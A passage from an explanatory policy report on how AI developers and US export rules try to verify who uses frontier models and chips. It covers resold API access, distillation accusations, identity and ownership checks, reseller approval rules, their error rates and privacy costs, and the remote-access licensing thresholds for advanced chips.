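| Company that hosts or protects the reseller's website | Fees, and no investigation to pay for | Staff time and a customer |

The people who open the accounts earn little, but the work seems easy and harms nobody they know. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that people doing informal work often care only about getting paid: "Who pays doesn't matter, especially when it's just a small amount." Warning account openers about the terms of service would probably have little effect.

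Some customers buy resold access because the developer doesn't offer its model where they live, and they would otherwise have to use a different one. Others could buy directly but prefer the discount. Many sellers ask for no personal information and accept cryptocurrency, which helps customers who want to stay anonymous. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) lists cryptocurrency among the things that help this market work, though Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments.

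Customers who buy discounted access without asking questions can be defrauded. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

Developers also give up revenue when they close a paying false account. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the traffic in its reports was paid for. At an assumed five cents per exchange, the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba would be worth about $7.5 million. Anthropic would give that up if it expected to lose much more to a rival model trained on the answers. A cloud company that resells Claude would bear less of that loss, so it has less reason to scrutinize paying customers.

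### What companies tell one another

Because resellers use several clouds and developers, each company sees only part of a network. In one of Anthropic's cases, Zhipu used Claude to grade answers from another American developer's model, which it was allegedly copying. Anthropic could therefore see signs of the campaign that would not have appeared in the other developer's own records.

In February, Anthropic said it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These are traces that might help others recognise the same user, such as a network address, a web domain or a pattern in the requests. Anthropic didn't say how many accounts the recipients had closed as a result. It also used information from other companies to confirm some of its attributions.

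The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives the largest developers a regular channel for such exchanges. In 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The members include the biggest American cloud providers, but small cloud companies and honest resellers would normally be outside the arrangement, and a banned network may try them next.

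Developers publish much less than they share privately. In its September report, Anthropic published web domains and a network address linked to a dating-app fraud, but gave other identifying details only to Apple and Google. For the distillation campaigns, it published company names, totals and a small sample of the techniques. A full list of the signs it looks for would help other companies detect the same networks, but the networks could also use it to avoid detection.

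Some indicators could also harm innocent people if companies treated them as proof. Okta warns that blocking household internet connections is risky, because fraudsters route their traffic through ordinary homes. A shared list might contain the internet address of a family that has never used Claude. It would be safer for companies to look for other evidence before closing an account.

Companies that receive a warning may also decide not to act. Before publishing its findings, Okta notified Anthropic, Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, and Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but as of 16 July it had declined to act on a second domain connected with the service. Okta doesn't give Cloudflare's reasons, which might have included doubt about the evidence.

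### Customers who say they are innocent

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Anthropic's models. The user claimed that Anthropic had accused the company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. According to the post, the company trains no models.

This complaint is unverified, and the user could be an innocent customer, a guilty one, or someone who made the story up. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports that the user published neither the message from Anthropic nor any other document, and wrote nothing further in the discussion. By 26 November, Anthropic had not commented publicly. Readers gave the post more than 450 points, which reflects their interest but doesn't confirm the complaint.

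Even so, an honest customer could plausibly face such an accusation. The user suggested that the company's automated tests, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, might have caused it. Such tests send many similar requests in quick succession and save the answers for comparison. Someone collecting training data does much the same. The two differ in how the answers are used afterwards, which the developer can't see.

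Several people in the discussion thought a stolen API key was more likely. Anthropic's findings make this credible, because a developer initially attributes a thief's use of a key to the key's owner. In one case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A distiller or reseller using a stolen key could make its owner look guilty, and the owner might learn of the theft only when accused.

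A mistake is more serious when a provider acts against a whole organisation. If Anthropic wrongly bans one of a company's 50 accounts, the other employees can keep working, but if it wrongly attributes the activity to the whole company, all 50 may lose access. A provider therefore needs stronger evidence to act against an organisation than to temporarily block one account.

The February disclosure includes no estimate of how many honest accounts Anthropic closed by mistake. The company could estimate this by having staff who were not involved in the original decisions review a random sample of bans. Counting successful appeals would be less reliable, since some honest customers would switch providers without appealing and some dishonest ones would win their appeals.

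A customer can't prove that it has never trained a model on Claude's answers, but it can often explain the traffic that caused suspicion. KIberblick recommends using separate keys for testing and for live products, and keeping records of which program sent which requests. A company could then show the code for its tests and compare its records with the dates in question. If they don't match, someone may have stolen a key.

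To do this, the customer needs to know which key and which period the accusation concerns. A provider could supply both without revealing exactly how it detected the activity. Twenty-four hours might be enough to disable a key and find the program that used it, but probably not to investigate a theft, especially over a weekend. The provider could block the suspicious key at once and, unless the customer's other keys show the same activity, leave them working for a week or two while it investigates.

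## Identity and eligibility checks in operation at model providers

Model developers have responded to false accounts by asking more customers to prove who they are. OpenAI started checking the people behind API accounts in April 2025, and Anthropic introduced similar checks a year later. In November 2026, both companies added usage rules on resale, and Anthropic restated its rule on foreign ownership.

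| Check | Who has to pass it | What triggers it | Evidence | Customers of clouds and resellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verification, since April 2025 | People and organisations with OpenAI accounts | Asking for certain models, features or programmes | Photo ID, sometimes with a selfie; company records | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's verification, since April 2026 | People and organisations that use Claude | Use of certain capabilities, routine checks, signs of a breach of the rules | Photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie; company name, address and registration number | Not mentioned |
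| Anthropic's region and ownership rule, restated from 12 November 2026 | Everyone who uses Claude | Applies at all times | An identity check, if Anthropic asks for one | Covered |
| OpenAI's approval rule, from 20 November 2026 | Services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models | Offering that access | Not specified in the policy | Resellers and routers need approval; existing agreements still apply |

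"Not mentioned" refers to the two companies' help pages as of August 2026.

### Identity documents

When OpenAI's check began, developers who wanted its most advanced models had to show a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Business Standard (2025). OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. IT Brew (2025) quoted Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the check a "baby step". She warned that treating this kind of check as sufficient would create a false sense of security, because AI is so hard to monitor.

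By August 2026 OpenAI had two checks, identity verification and business verification, and a product could require either or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, identity verification requires an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Business verification requires the organisation's legal name and address, and OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official documents and proof that the applicant has authority to apply. OpenAI may compare this information with government registration or tax records. Checking those records is better than relying on the customer's papers alone, although in some countries companies fill in their own register entries and nobody checks them.

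A customer that fails OpenAI's check keeps the access it already had, so the check protects restricted models and features but doesn't remove a suspicious customer from the rest of the service. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services. *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that OpenAI makes no exceptions to this.

One person can now verify only one account or organisation, whereas under the 90-day rule they could verify about four a year. Getting 1,000 organisations verified within a year therefore takes 1,000 willing people instead of about 250. At the dollar or two that account openers in Indonesia earned, the extra 750 people would cost at most about $1,500. The true cost is probably higher, because people may want more to hand over a passport and a photograph of their face, but nobody has published a figure.

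Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure. An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic uses the check for "a few use cases", so it may never apply to many customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can prompt a check.

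The selfie makes a stolen passport much less useful, because the thief's face has to match the photograph. It doesn't stop people like the Indonesian account openers, who can pass the check with their own passports and then hand the account to someone else.

### Where customers are and who owns them

Anthropic had long refused to serve certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions got access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic closed that route by excluding companies controlled by owners in those regions (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, described this as the first such policy at a major US AI company and reported an estimated revenue loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

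On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced new wording for its regional policy, effective 12 November, and called it a clarification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that an organisation is ineligible if it is incorporated or has its headquarters in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there own a majority of it or control it. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, the rule applies wherever the organisation's employees live and covers Claude models bought through clouds and resellers. The newspaper adds that Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing and wanted to remove customers who were breaking the policy.

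Some Russian media reported the change as a ban on Russians. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) corrected them, noting that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company can use Claude. For example, a Russian engineer in Berlin may use it at a German-owned firm. If a Moscow company buys 60% of that firm, the firm becomes ineligible and none of its staff, including Germans, can use Claude there.

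Ownership through several companies is harder to assess. If a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German firm, the Shenzhen company's economic share of the German firm is 36%. The German firm is still ineligible, because the Shenzhen company can outvote the other owners at both levels and therefore controls it.

The documents Anthropic asks for are poorly suited to this rule. A passport shows citizenship, which doesn't decide eligibility, and it doesn't show where the holder lives or who owns the holder's employer. Anthropic can use the registration number to look up the German firm, but the register may name only the Singapore company. As of August 2026, the published list of evidence didn't include a statement of ownership, though Anthropic may ask for one in individual cases. Similarly, the banks in the undercover tests asked for the director's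 passport but didn't identify the owner.

Login IP addresses are better evidence of location, and Anthropic already has them. They are still imperfect because a customer can route a connection through another country, and an honest customer may use a company network that sends all its traffic through a foreign office.

### Approval for companies that pass on access

From 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, needs OpenAI's approval first. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), these applications must still follow the rest of the policies.

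OpenAI used to review applications much more widely. Its policy change log shows that it removed the wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and chose to rely on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back advance review for a much smaller group.

It isn't always clear who belongs to that group. A travel website that uses GPT to draft itineraries is plainly exempt, and a service that sells keys for calling GPT plainly needs approval. A chat application that adds a line of instructions to whatever its users type and sends it to the model is harder to classify. Its operator could reasonably argue that the chat is the application's own feature, but a reseller could make the same argument, so OpenAI will probably have to look at how people use the product as well as how the operator describes it.

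*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, paraphrases the duties in OpenAI's announcement. An approved service must keep its safeguards in line with OpenAI's, investigate and act on suspected violations, and cooperate with other services so that a user banned by one can't continue at another. The last duty resembles the binding list of refusals in the earlier example, which cut the share of false applicants who get in from 88% to 10%.

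A ban at one service carries over to another only if the second service can recognise the user. OpenAI lets intermediaries such as routers attach a "Safety ID" to each end user, which distinguishes users without telling OpenAI who they are. If two routers generate these IDs differently, the same person will have a different ID at each, and a ban at the first won't carry over. The routers could generate matching IDs from a verified identity document, but then they would have to collect the documents. According to Huxiu, OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how enforcement will work.

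The conflict is sharpest at services that advertise anonymity. Huxiu's example is b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which reportedly had over two million users by July 2026. Customers can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects that b.ai will have to change considerably or stop offering GPT, whereas OpenRouter, which has a large legitimate business to protect, is well placed to pass a review.

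Another reason to vet these companies is that the operators themselves may be malicious, whoever their customers are. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study cited by Huxiu, tested 28 paid and 400 free relay services. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal login details that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency. A review could keep such operators off an approved list, though those who already use other people's accounts are unlikely to apply.

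A Huxiu article suggests that OpenAI chose approval over a ban because resellers bring in customers it can't easily reach and supervise them on its behalf. This is speculation, but it fits the incentives. A reseller that loses GPT can switch its customers to other models within minutes, so a total ban would cost OpenAI revenue. Approval also gives OpenAI some power over prices and terms. Established services could benefit too if small competitors find the review too slow or expensive.

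Anthropic is more restrictive. Its *Usage Policy* forbids reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", which includes sending other people's requests through a consumer subscription and misrepresenting which product is in use. A news report, *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), lists this among the additions of 12 November, along with a ban on stolen or fictitious payment details. Authorised resellers can continue. The rule makes it easier for Anthropic to justify closing unauthorised resellers' accounts, but it still has to detect them.

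### Who answers for the final user

A student who uses GPT through a tutoring company's website may never show OpenAI any identification. OpenAI has at most verified the company, and the company may know the student only by an email address. Contracts address this gap by making each customer responsible for its own users.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to ensure that their end users follow OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic's commercial terms bind customers and their users to Anthropic's usage and regional policies. The law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) points out that a company with a public chatbot can therefore get into trouble for what strangers type into it, and recommends that companies check whether their own terms cover this.

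The clouds that sell other developers' models rely on much the same arrangement:

| Route to the model | What the seller or developer asks | Who answers for the final user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | A one-time form about intended use, with access immediately after submission | Amazon's customer |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Agreement that the customer and its users will stay within supported countries (terms of March 2024) | Google's customer |
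| GPT through an approved router | Safeguards and investigations that meet OpenAI's requirements | The router, and then its customer |
| Either model through OpenRouter | An optional code for each of an application's users | The application |

The 2024 terms for Google's cloud may be out of date, but Anthropic's current usage policy applies to customers of every cloud that offers Claude, including Microsoft's. None of this requires the cloud to check an end user's passport. If a cloud sells to a software company, which sells to a school, which gives accounts to pupils, three contracts separate the cloud from the pupils.

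OpenAI can depend less on the customer by acting on the codes that customers attach to requests to identify individual users. Under its guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI can block access to the model for a code associated with risky biological or chemical requests. The customer must then prevent the blocked person from opening a new account, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. If one student at a tutoring company with 5,000 students asks for help with a pathogen, OpenAI can block that student without interrupting everyone else's work.

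According to the same guidance, OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual code. If it blocks a biology student by mistake, it can restore her access only by giving her a new code, which looks just like the evasion the block is supposed to prevent. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be lenient, since it loses her subscription if she leaves. If OpenAI had to record why it issued each new code, it could review such cases later.

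### Access for professionals

A security tester and an attacker may make the same request of a model, so developers have set up programmes that relax some safeguards for people who can show a professional need. Anthropic's usage policy lists two, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. Under the policy, being blocked doesn't by itself mean that a user has broken a rule.

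OpenAI decides some exceptions case by case. Under its usage policies, it considers factors including the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception applies only to the approved partner and use. National security and law enforcement uses also need approval.

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives approved customers access to certain models for security work, but approval doesn't establish which computers they may attack. A bank might hire an approved firm to test its website, and the firm's AI agent might find a way into a supplier's server. Neither the firm's approval nor the bank's permission covers that server. In its developer guidance, OpenAI tells customers to check each sensitive action against the agreed scope, refuse unauthorised ones and have a person review doubtful ones. If nobody is available to review an action, the software should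 stop.

This advice is sensible, but following it is up to the customer. OpenAI can see the requests afterwards, because approved customers don't automatically get zero data retention, under which OpenAI would keep no prompts. It can use the stored prompts to compare what the firm does in June with what it described in March. But a security firm may have equally good reasons not to want its clients' weaknesses stored at another company.

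Biology presents a harder problem, because a model's owner may be unable to tell from a request, or even from the answer, whether a new protein would be dangerous. *Know Your Scientist*, a 2026 proposal for AI tools that design proteins, borrows from the rules against money laundering and has three tiers:

1. A research institution vouches for its own scientists and takes responsibility for vetting them.
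2. The tool compares its designs with known dangerous sequences and tries to predict what they would do.
3. The provider watches how each scientist uses the tool over time and looks for work that doesn't fit the declared project.

Each tier can catch some people the others miss. A stranger who invents a university post should fail the first tier, because the university has no record of him. A real employee with bad intentions would pass it, and might also pass the second tier by designing something unlike any known toxin. The third tier might still catch him if, for example, he declared a project on crop enzymes but his designs were unrelated to them.

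The first tier takes little work because a university already knows whom it employs. But the university gains from its scientists' research and would bear little of the harm from misuse, so it has the same incentive to be lenient as a cloud company with a paying customer. The proposal would make the institution accountable to counter this incentive. Honest independent scientists would also have difficulty under the proposal, as would honest laboratories in countries whose institutions the provider doesn't recognise.

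The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biosecurity, has published a "managed access" framework for biological AI tools. A tool's developer first considers how much harm it could do, then decides who should be able to use it and with what safeguards. Tools with little potential for harm can stay open to everyone, so most biologists don't have to prove anything. However, this approach depends heavily on the developer's initial judgement of the risk, and a tool's uses may only become clear after people have used it for a while.

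### What is known about errors

Neither company's help page gives an error rate for its checks. EconoTimes reported that, as of 12 November 2026, Anthropic had not released how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from user complaints.

Some users with Chinese passports reported contradictory decisions. One said their passport passed review but Anthropic later revoked their access. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. Others passed with Chinese passports and kept using Claude. These decisions could all be correct, because the rule depends on location and ownership, and two people with the same passport may live in different countries. The users' posts don't give enough detail to tell whether any were mistakes, and Anthropic hasn't explained the individual cases.

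Other complaints concern the procedure. Some users told to provide a second ID couldn't change the document type they had selected, and the support pages kept redirecting others. A developer who posts as ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture of an ID to OpenAI, which the rules don't allow. OpenAI rejected it, and the developer then couldn't apply again. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another user complained that Persona, the company that checks the documents, had accepted their ID but OpenAI had still refused access.

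Complaints like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. Judging that would require knowing how many people OpenAI has checked, because people who pass rarely write about it.

The two companies treat failed attempts differently. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still fail, and those who think it has wrongly banned them can appeal. OpenAI's staff can't override a result or give further details, and a customer might not get another try. If 2% of 100,000 honest customers fail because of a bad photograph, 2,000 people lose access to the restricted features. If nine in ten of them pass on a second attempt, the number falls to 200. A second attempt also helps forgers. If a forger had a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise the overall chance to 19%. It doesn't help a recruit with a genuine passport,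 who usually passes the first time.

Resale prices are indirect evidence of false acceptance. If identity checks made accounts much harder to obtain, resellers would have to charge more. In the spring and summer of 2026, investigators found resold access at 10% to 30% of the official price. In late October, Huxiu reported 5% to 30% for access from pooled accounts. The comparison is loose, because Huxiu doesn't date its figures or separate Claude from GPT, and many pooled accounts are stolen or never reach a check. Still, there is no sign that the checks have made resold access expensive.

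Tracking the prices of verified and unverified accounts for the same model would be a better way to measure this. The difference would roughly equal the cost of getting someone through the check. At $2, the check would mostly inconvenience honest people, while at $200, many resellers couldn't afford to get past it.

### Privacy and nationality

An honest customer has to give a company a copy of their passport and often a photo of their face. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Claude users were worried about how these records would be handled. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, though its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for instance to decide an appeal. Anthropic also promises not to train models on the images and to disclose them only when the law requires it.

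These limits are meaningful, but customers have to take them on trust, and the images still exist. If an image leaks, the customer can't change their face as they would a password. The complaint on OpenAI's forum suggests that OpenAI has also used Persona, so one firm may hold identity documents for customers of both developers. If so, a theft from Persona could affect many people, and the two developers' checks aren't independent.

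Persona could reduce the risk by telling the developer only what it needs to know, for example that the customer is a real person with a residence permit from a supported country, and then deleting the images. But then nobody could re-examine the document if the customer appealed or the police asked about a serious crime. Storing the images for a short, fixed period would be a reasonable compromise.

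Neither company bars people from ordinary use because of citizenship alone, but the choice of accepted documents can have a similar effect. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, while OpenAI accepts only those from countries and territories it supports. OpenAI's list includes residence permits and driving licences, so an Iranian engineer who has lived in Canada for years can probably use a Canadian document. An engineer who arrived last month with only an Iranian passport may have to wait for a Canadian one. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tried to work out whether a Russian ID would qualify. One had found the Russian internal passport among the document types in the checking software, although OpenAI doesn't support Russia.

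The burden also depends on when the check happens. A developer who must show an ID before trying a new model loses a few minutes, or at worst has to use an older one. Some Claude users who received identity prompts in November had been paying for a year or longer, and for some the check interrupted programming work. A company that has built its product on the model has much more to lose from a sudden check than a new customer does, even if the company passes. Unless a customer is doing serious harm, the provider could give established customers a week's notice and let them keep working until then.

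## Laws that require checks, and what is known of their effect

OpenAI and Anthropic check their customers by choice and can change the checks at any time. The US government has tried to require checks by companies that rent out chips, first through rules for American cloud companies and more recently through conditions on exported chips. The Biden administration never finished the cloud rules, and the most far-reaching conditions on exported chips took effect on 19 November 2026.

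### From hackers' servers to AI chips

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was mainly aimed at foreign hackers, who rent American servers because the traffic looks domestic and who can abandon a server before investigators reach it.

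The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to have a written procedure for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make sure their foreign resellers followed one too. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled the scheme Egan and Heim had recommended a few months before, except that it covered small foreign customers as well as large ones. The administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final version.

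That month it published another plan based on export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. One customer could have received chips with up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s. Data-centre operators approved in advance could have built new sites without a licence for each shipment. Some operators would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

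Under that system, the government would have vetted the main operators itself. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

BIS guidance from the same month told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 7,100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. BIS also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited the renting of computing power to China, which left exporters without a clear rule about who could rent the chips in these data centres.

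In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, replacing a policy of refusal. The revision's conditions include adequate security procedures at the recipient and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

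Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that, as another condition, exporters must require the final recipients to screen their own customers and users, in particular for names on US prohibited lists. An American exporter would then depend on a cloud company in Hangzhou, for example, to turn away a paying Chinese customer because the United States objects to that customer. The exporter can put this duty in a contract, but would find it hard to check whether the company carried it out.

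### When renting out a chip needs a licence

The November rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", deals with chips outside China that Chinese companies rent. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Its main provision is section 744.24 of the US export regulations. A company needs a licence under it if all of the following are true:

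1. The company exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, a server that contains one, or related software or technology.
2. The item is going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. The data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.
4. The company knows this. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

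A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the countries, which include Belarus, Cuba and North Korea, but China accounts for nearly all the demand that worries US officials. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is restricted, but a Singapore company that employs Chinese engineers is not, unless someone in a restricted country owns or controls it.

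BIS decides each application case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. WilmerHale point out that American cloud companies get no exception for their foreign data centres. Server makers also can't use the rule that normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American parts from US export law. A computer assembled in Taiwan around chips under US export controls is therefore controlled just as the chips would be.

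The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the system does nothing except rank, filter or suggest products and content, and the company using the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. Suppose a shopping company rents 2,000 chips for product recommendations and uses them at night to train a chatbot. It would lose the exemption, but the data centre's operator might not notice, because recommender systems also have to be trained.

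The rule also applies to chips that arrived years ago. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the chips. For example, if a data centre in Osaka bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Japanese banks and rented 800 of them to a Chinese company in 2027, it would need a licence for the new tenant. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

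Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that a pending application isn't enough. An operator that continues without a licence after that faces "future export restrictions". The deadline applies to a "significant volume" of computing power. The text doesn't define this phrase, but WilmerHale think BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP.

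Some rentals are far above that level. The 15,000 B200 chips that Tencent could use at a Japanese cloud provider have an aggregate TPP of about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would come to about 83 million if they are B200s. If these arrangements are still running, the rule clearly covers them.

The rule also covers ways of getting computing power other than renting it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS also tightened the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to make it harder for Chinese designers to have their own AI chips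 made abroad.

### Counting to 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. For newer chips, National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough, so the rule will cover smaller orders as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold.

The total depends on which chips BIS counts together. It adds up the access that a data centre provides at one site or across linked data centres. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the rule as defining linked data centres by whether they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough to link them. The table applies this to H100s rented by restricted companies.

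| Arrangement | H100s in total | Aggregate TPP counted together | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer at one site | 757 | 11.98 million | No |
| One customer at two linked sites, 400 at each | 800 | 12.67 million | Yes |
| One customer at three unlinked operators, 700 at each | 2,100 | 11.08 million at each | No |
| Two unrelated customers at one site, 400 each | 800 | 12.67 million or 6.33 million | Unclear |

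The customer of the three unlinked operators has access to more than 33 million TPP, almost three times the threshold, yet none of the operators needs a licence under section 744.24. A chip maker that supplies all three might know this, but as law firms describe the test, it applies to the amount at each data centre or linked group, not to the customer's total.

An older provision could still apply to them. In the rule's preamble, BIS states that a licence is also needed when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than half of the total compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this test, which has no minimum size. If each operator owns 1,000 H100s, the customer uses 70% of each site's compute, so a licence would be needed at all three. Each operator would have to own at least 1,400 equally fast chips for neither test to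 apply.

The customer might also link the three sites itself by connecting its machines there to train one model. BIS could then argue that the sites had become a unified whole, although the operators had never dealt with one another. The operators could reply that their own networks remained separate and that they did not know about the connection. Traffic records would help settle the dispute.

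This gap matters less for the largest jobs. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so a customer using at most 757 at each operator would need 39 unlinked operators. For a medium-sized project, three or four might be enough. The threshold also limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long, so 757 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months without exceeding it.

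It is unclear whether BIS adds unrelated restricted customers together when it applies the threshold. The preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". WilmerHale describe the threshold as a total for all the companies within the rule's scope, while Katten describe it as an amount for a single company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the point unresolved. A cautious operator would add the customers together, because ten Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each could exceed the threshold jointly even if none does alone.

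Chips are difficult to count when customers share them. A tenant that rents 400 machines for its sole use has access to 400 machines. But if a company runs an AI service on 5,000 chips for 1,000 customers, one of them Chinese, it could reasonably count that customer's average share of the chips, the number it uses in its busiest hour or, on a strict reading, every chip that might handle its requests. The result could be anything from a few chips to 5,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and the counting method in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

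### Answering for a customer's customer

The rule extends to companies that the data centre has never dealt with. BIS explains in the preamble that computing power is "for" a restricted company if the data centre's customer trains models for that company, takes part in training them or supplies it with models. For example, a Taiwanese server maker might sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Osaka, which rents 800 of them to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company might then rent those to a software firm in Amsterdam, which trains a model for a company in Shenzhen.

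If the server maker knows about the Shenzhen company when it sells the chips, it needs a licence. If it doesn't know, and no licence is otherwise necessary, it must warn the data centre that such a use would need one. The data centre must then get a licence if it learns what the chips are for. The Amsterdam firm might be the only company in the chain that knew about the Shenzhen company from the start.

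BIS doesn't accept a server maker's ignorance of a restricted use as an excuse if the maker never asked. The maker has to obtain enough information about the data centre's own KYC checks to show that it had no knowledge of such a use. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review, BIS added this requirement to stop companies from escaping the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight think the wording makes control relevant as well as ownership. A founder in Shanghai with 20% of the shares and most of the votes could therefore matter more than a Chinese fund with 40% of the shares and no say in the business.

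A data centre that won't or can't answer creates a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. A supplier that doesn't ask may therefore lose the sale or break the law, whereas the undercover emails showed that a seller of shell companies usually lost nothing by not asking.

For large sales, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed $30,000 each, 800 H100s cost $24 million, so the maximum penalty would be about $48 million. If the supplier's profit is 10%, or $2.4 million, a one-in-20 chance of the full penalty has an expected cost equal to that profit.

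The rule, as law firms describe it, requires suppliers to collect the data centre's checks on its tenants but leaves open how far suppliers must test them. A data centre may gain more from a false answer than from admitting that it can't trace everyone, because the admission holds up the sale, while a list of tenants with no Chinese owners probably lets it go ahead. The supplier must keep the answer and be able to give it to BIS, which makes lying riskier, but detecting a lie still requires someone to compare the list with the data centre's bills and machines.

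Each extra company in the chain also makes the answer less reliable. In the Osaka example, the server maker depends on the data centre, the cloud company and the software firm. If each gives a full and accurate account nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent, the server maker gets accurate information from all three 73% of the time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect data centres to change their contracts to make customers disclose their own customers.

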